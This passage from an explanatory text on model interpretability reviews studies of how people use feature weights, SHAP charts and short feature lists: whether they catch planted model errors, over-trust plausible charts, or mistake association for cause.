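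To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. The table shows whether seeing the model's weights affected people's ability to correct such prices.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
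|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

One possible reason is that people who could work out the model's prediction had already written down a high number, which then influenced their own estimate. The fourth experiment dropped that step, but people who saw the weights were still worse at correcting the price when there was no warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore think it more likely that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

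These results come from members of the public using one kind of model for one task, and experts might do better. Even so, they count against the idea that an accurate, complete explanation is enough. The two weights and the constant term described the whole model, as the printed formula does at Ana's bank, but people still overlooked a mistake they could have found from the numbers on the screen.

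### Accepting a model because its list looks sensible

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether data scientists would use explanations to find faults. Each of 11 data scientists examined a model that used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and five used SHAP to explain a model built from decision trees.

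The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions peak at 38. Only four participants noticed a problem with age, and only one noticed that three job categories meant the same thing, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

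Researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists to test whether a nonsensical list would make people less willing to accept a model. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two-thirds gave it a favourable rating. Many participants relied on accuracy figures or their own experience, so the charts were not the only reason for the ratings.

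Neither study had a group without explanation tools, so neither could show that the tools made people worse at finding faults. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) compared such tools with an ordinary programming notebook. They asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar model and its data. People with ready-made charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as people with the notebook, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools that let people change inputs and compare cases did not solve the problem.

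Some of the wrong options were plausible guesses about the world. When asked what the model had predicted for one person, participants could choose the answer that it predicted a low income because the person had never married, even though the contributions in the chart added up to a high income.

The notebook group had some access to explanations, including code for calculating feature importance and links to further tools, so the experiment is better evidence that ready-made charts encourage quick, plausible answers than that explanations themselves are harmful. The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. In the 2020 survey, more experienced data scientists were less likely to accept nonsensical charts, but in the 2024 experiment experience did not seem to help. People who answered accurately tended to be more sceptical and less confident.

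Readers' satisfaction with an explanation isn't a good sign that they understand the model. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) describes an experiment on credit decisions in which people were less satisfied with a readable decision tree than with explanations that didn't reveal how the model worked.

People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a good model because its list looks strange. Haufe and colleagues describe a radiologist who would trust a cancer diagnosis based on tissue she had also identified as cancerous, but might dismiss the model if an explanation highlighted features unrelated to cancer. Those features could be suppressors that make the diagnosis more accurate. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a list's plausibility is weak evidence for or against a model.

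### Taking a list as complete or as causal

The evidence is less direct on whether people take a short list to be complete. In the study with 11 data scientists, two features recorded the same information about education, and such duplication can lower both features' rankings. Only three participants noticed the duplication, but the study didn't test what participants thought a shortened list had left out.

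Guo and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-14B, stand in for a human reader and decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, using between one and five of that model's most important sparse-autoencoder units. One or two units gave no measurable gain in accuracy, three gave a gain of 2 percentage points, and five gave a gain of 4. A very short list can therefore leave out information that a decision needs. Because the reader was a language model, the result doesn't show whether people would realise that something was missing. A more direct test would give people a short list and ask them what effect the unlisted features have.

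Evidence that people mistake association for cause comes mainly from individual remarks and expert experience. One of the 11 data scientists noticed the peak at age 38 and described it as a positive influence on income. The data scientist couldn't explain the peak but decided it made sense, although the researchers had created it by changing the records. A survey participant approved of a model that linked being widowed to higher income, reasoning that widowed people are more likely to inherit assets. Both treated a pattern in the model as a reason people earn more.

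The wording of the questions may have encouraged this. One question in the first study was about which features "affect the output Income", where "Income" could mean either the model's prediction or people's actual earnings. A clearer experiment would use separate questions for what would change the prediction and what would change a person's income.

According to Martens and colleagues, even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble distinguishing causes in the model from causes in the world. They base this on long experience in research and practice, which is good evidence that the confusion occurs but not of how common it is.

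### When a short list helps

Short lists have helped people predict what a model will do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants guessed the two-feature model's outputs most accurately. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two weights also made first estimates closer to the model's prediction before seeing that prediction, probably because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments. This would be useful to field workers who need to apply a simple rule themselves.

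The researchers also used the weights to find the model's weakness. They saw that a weight of $350,000 per bathroom would lead to absurd prices for small apartments with many bathrooms, and they designed their test cases around this. Many of the participants who missed the mistake could see the same weights, but they were trying to price apartments, not looking for ways to make the model fail.

A different kind of short list helped participants correct the model. In the fourth experiment, participants who saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms moved their estimates further from the model's excessive price than those who did not. The warning named only two features, and one of them, the number of bedrooms, was not in the model. The researchers chose these features because their values were unusual together. They knew in advance which apartments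 were unusual, but a real system would need a way to detect them.

In all these cases, people could apply the information to the specific case in front of them. They could multiply a floor area by its weight, or check whether three bathrooms made sense in a one-bedroom apartment. The highlighted hotel reviews also gave people something to check, in a task they did badly without help, although random highlighting worked too, which suggests that the choice of words mattered less. Deciding from a chart whether a whole model is ready to deploy is much harder, because the chart doesn't give people anything similar to check. If Ana's letter included the figures the bank had used, she could catch an error by comparing the recorded debt with her own statements.
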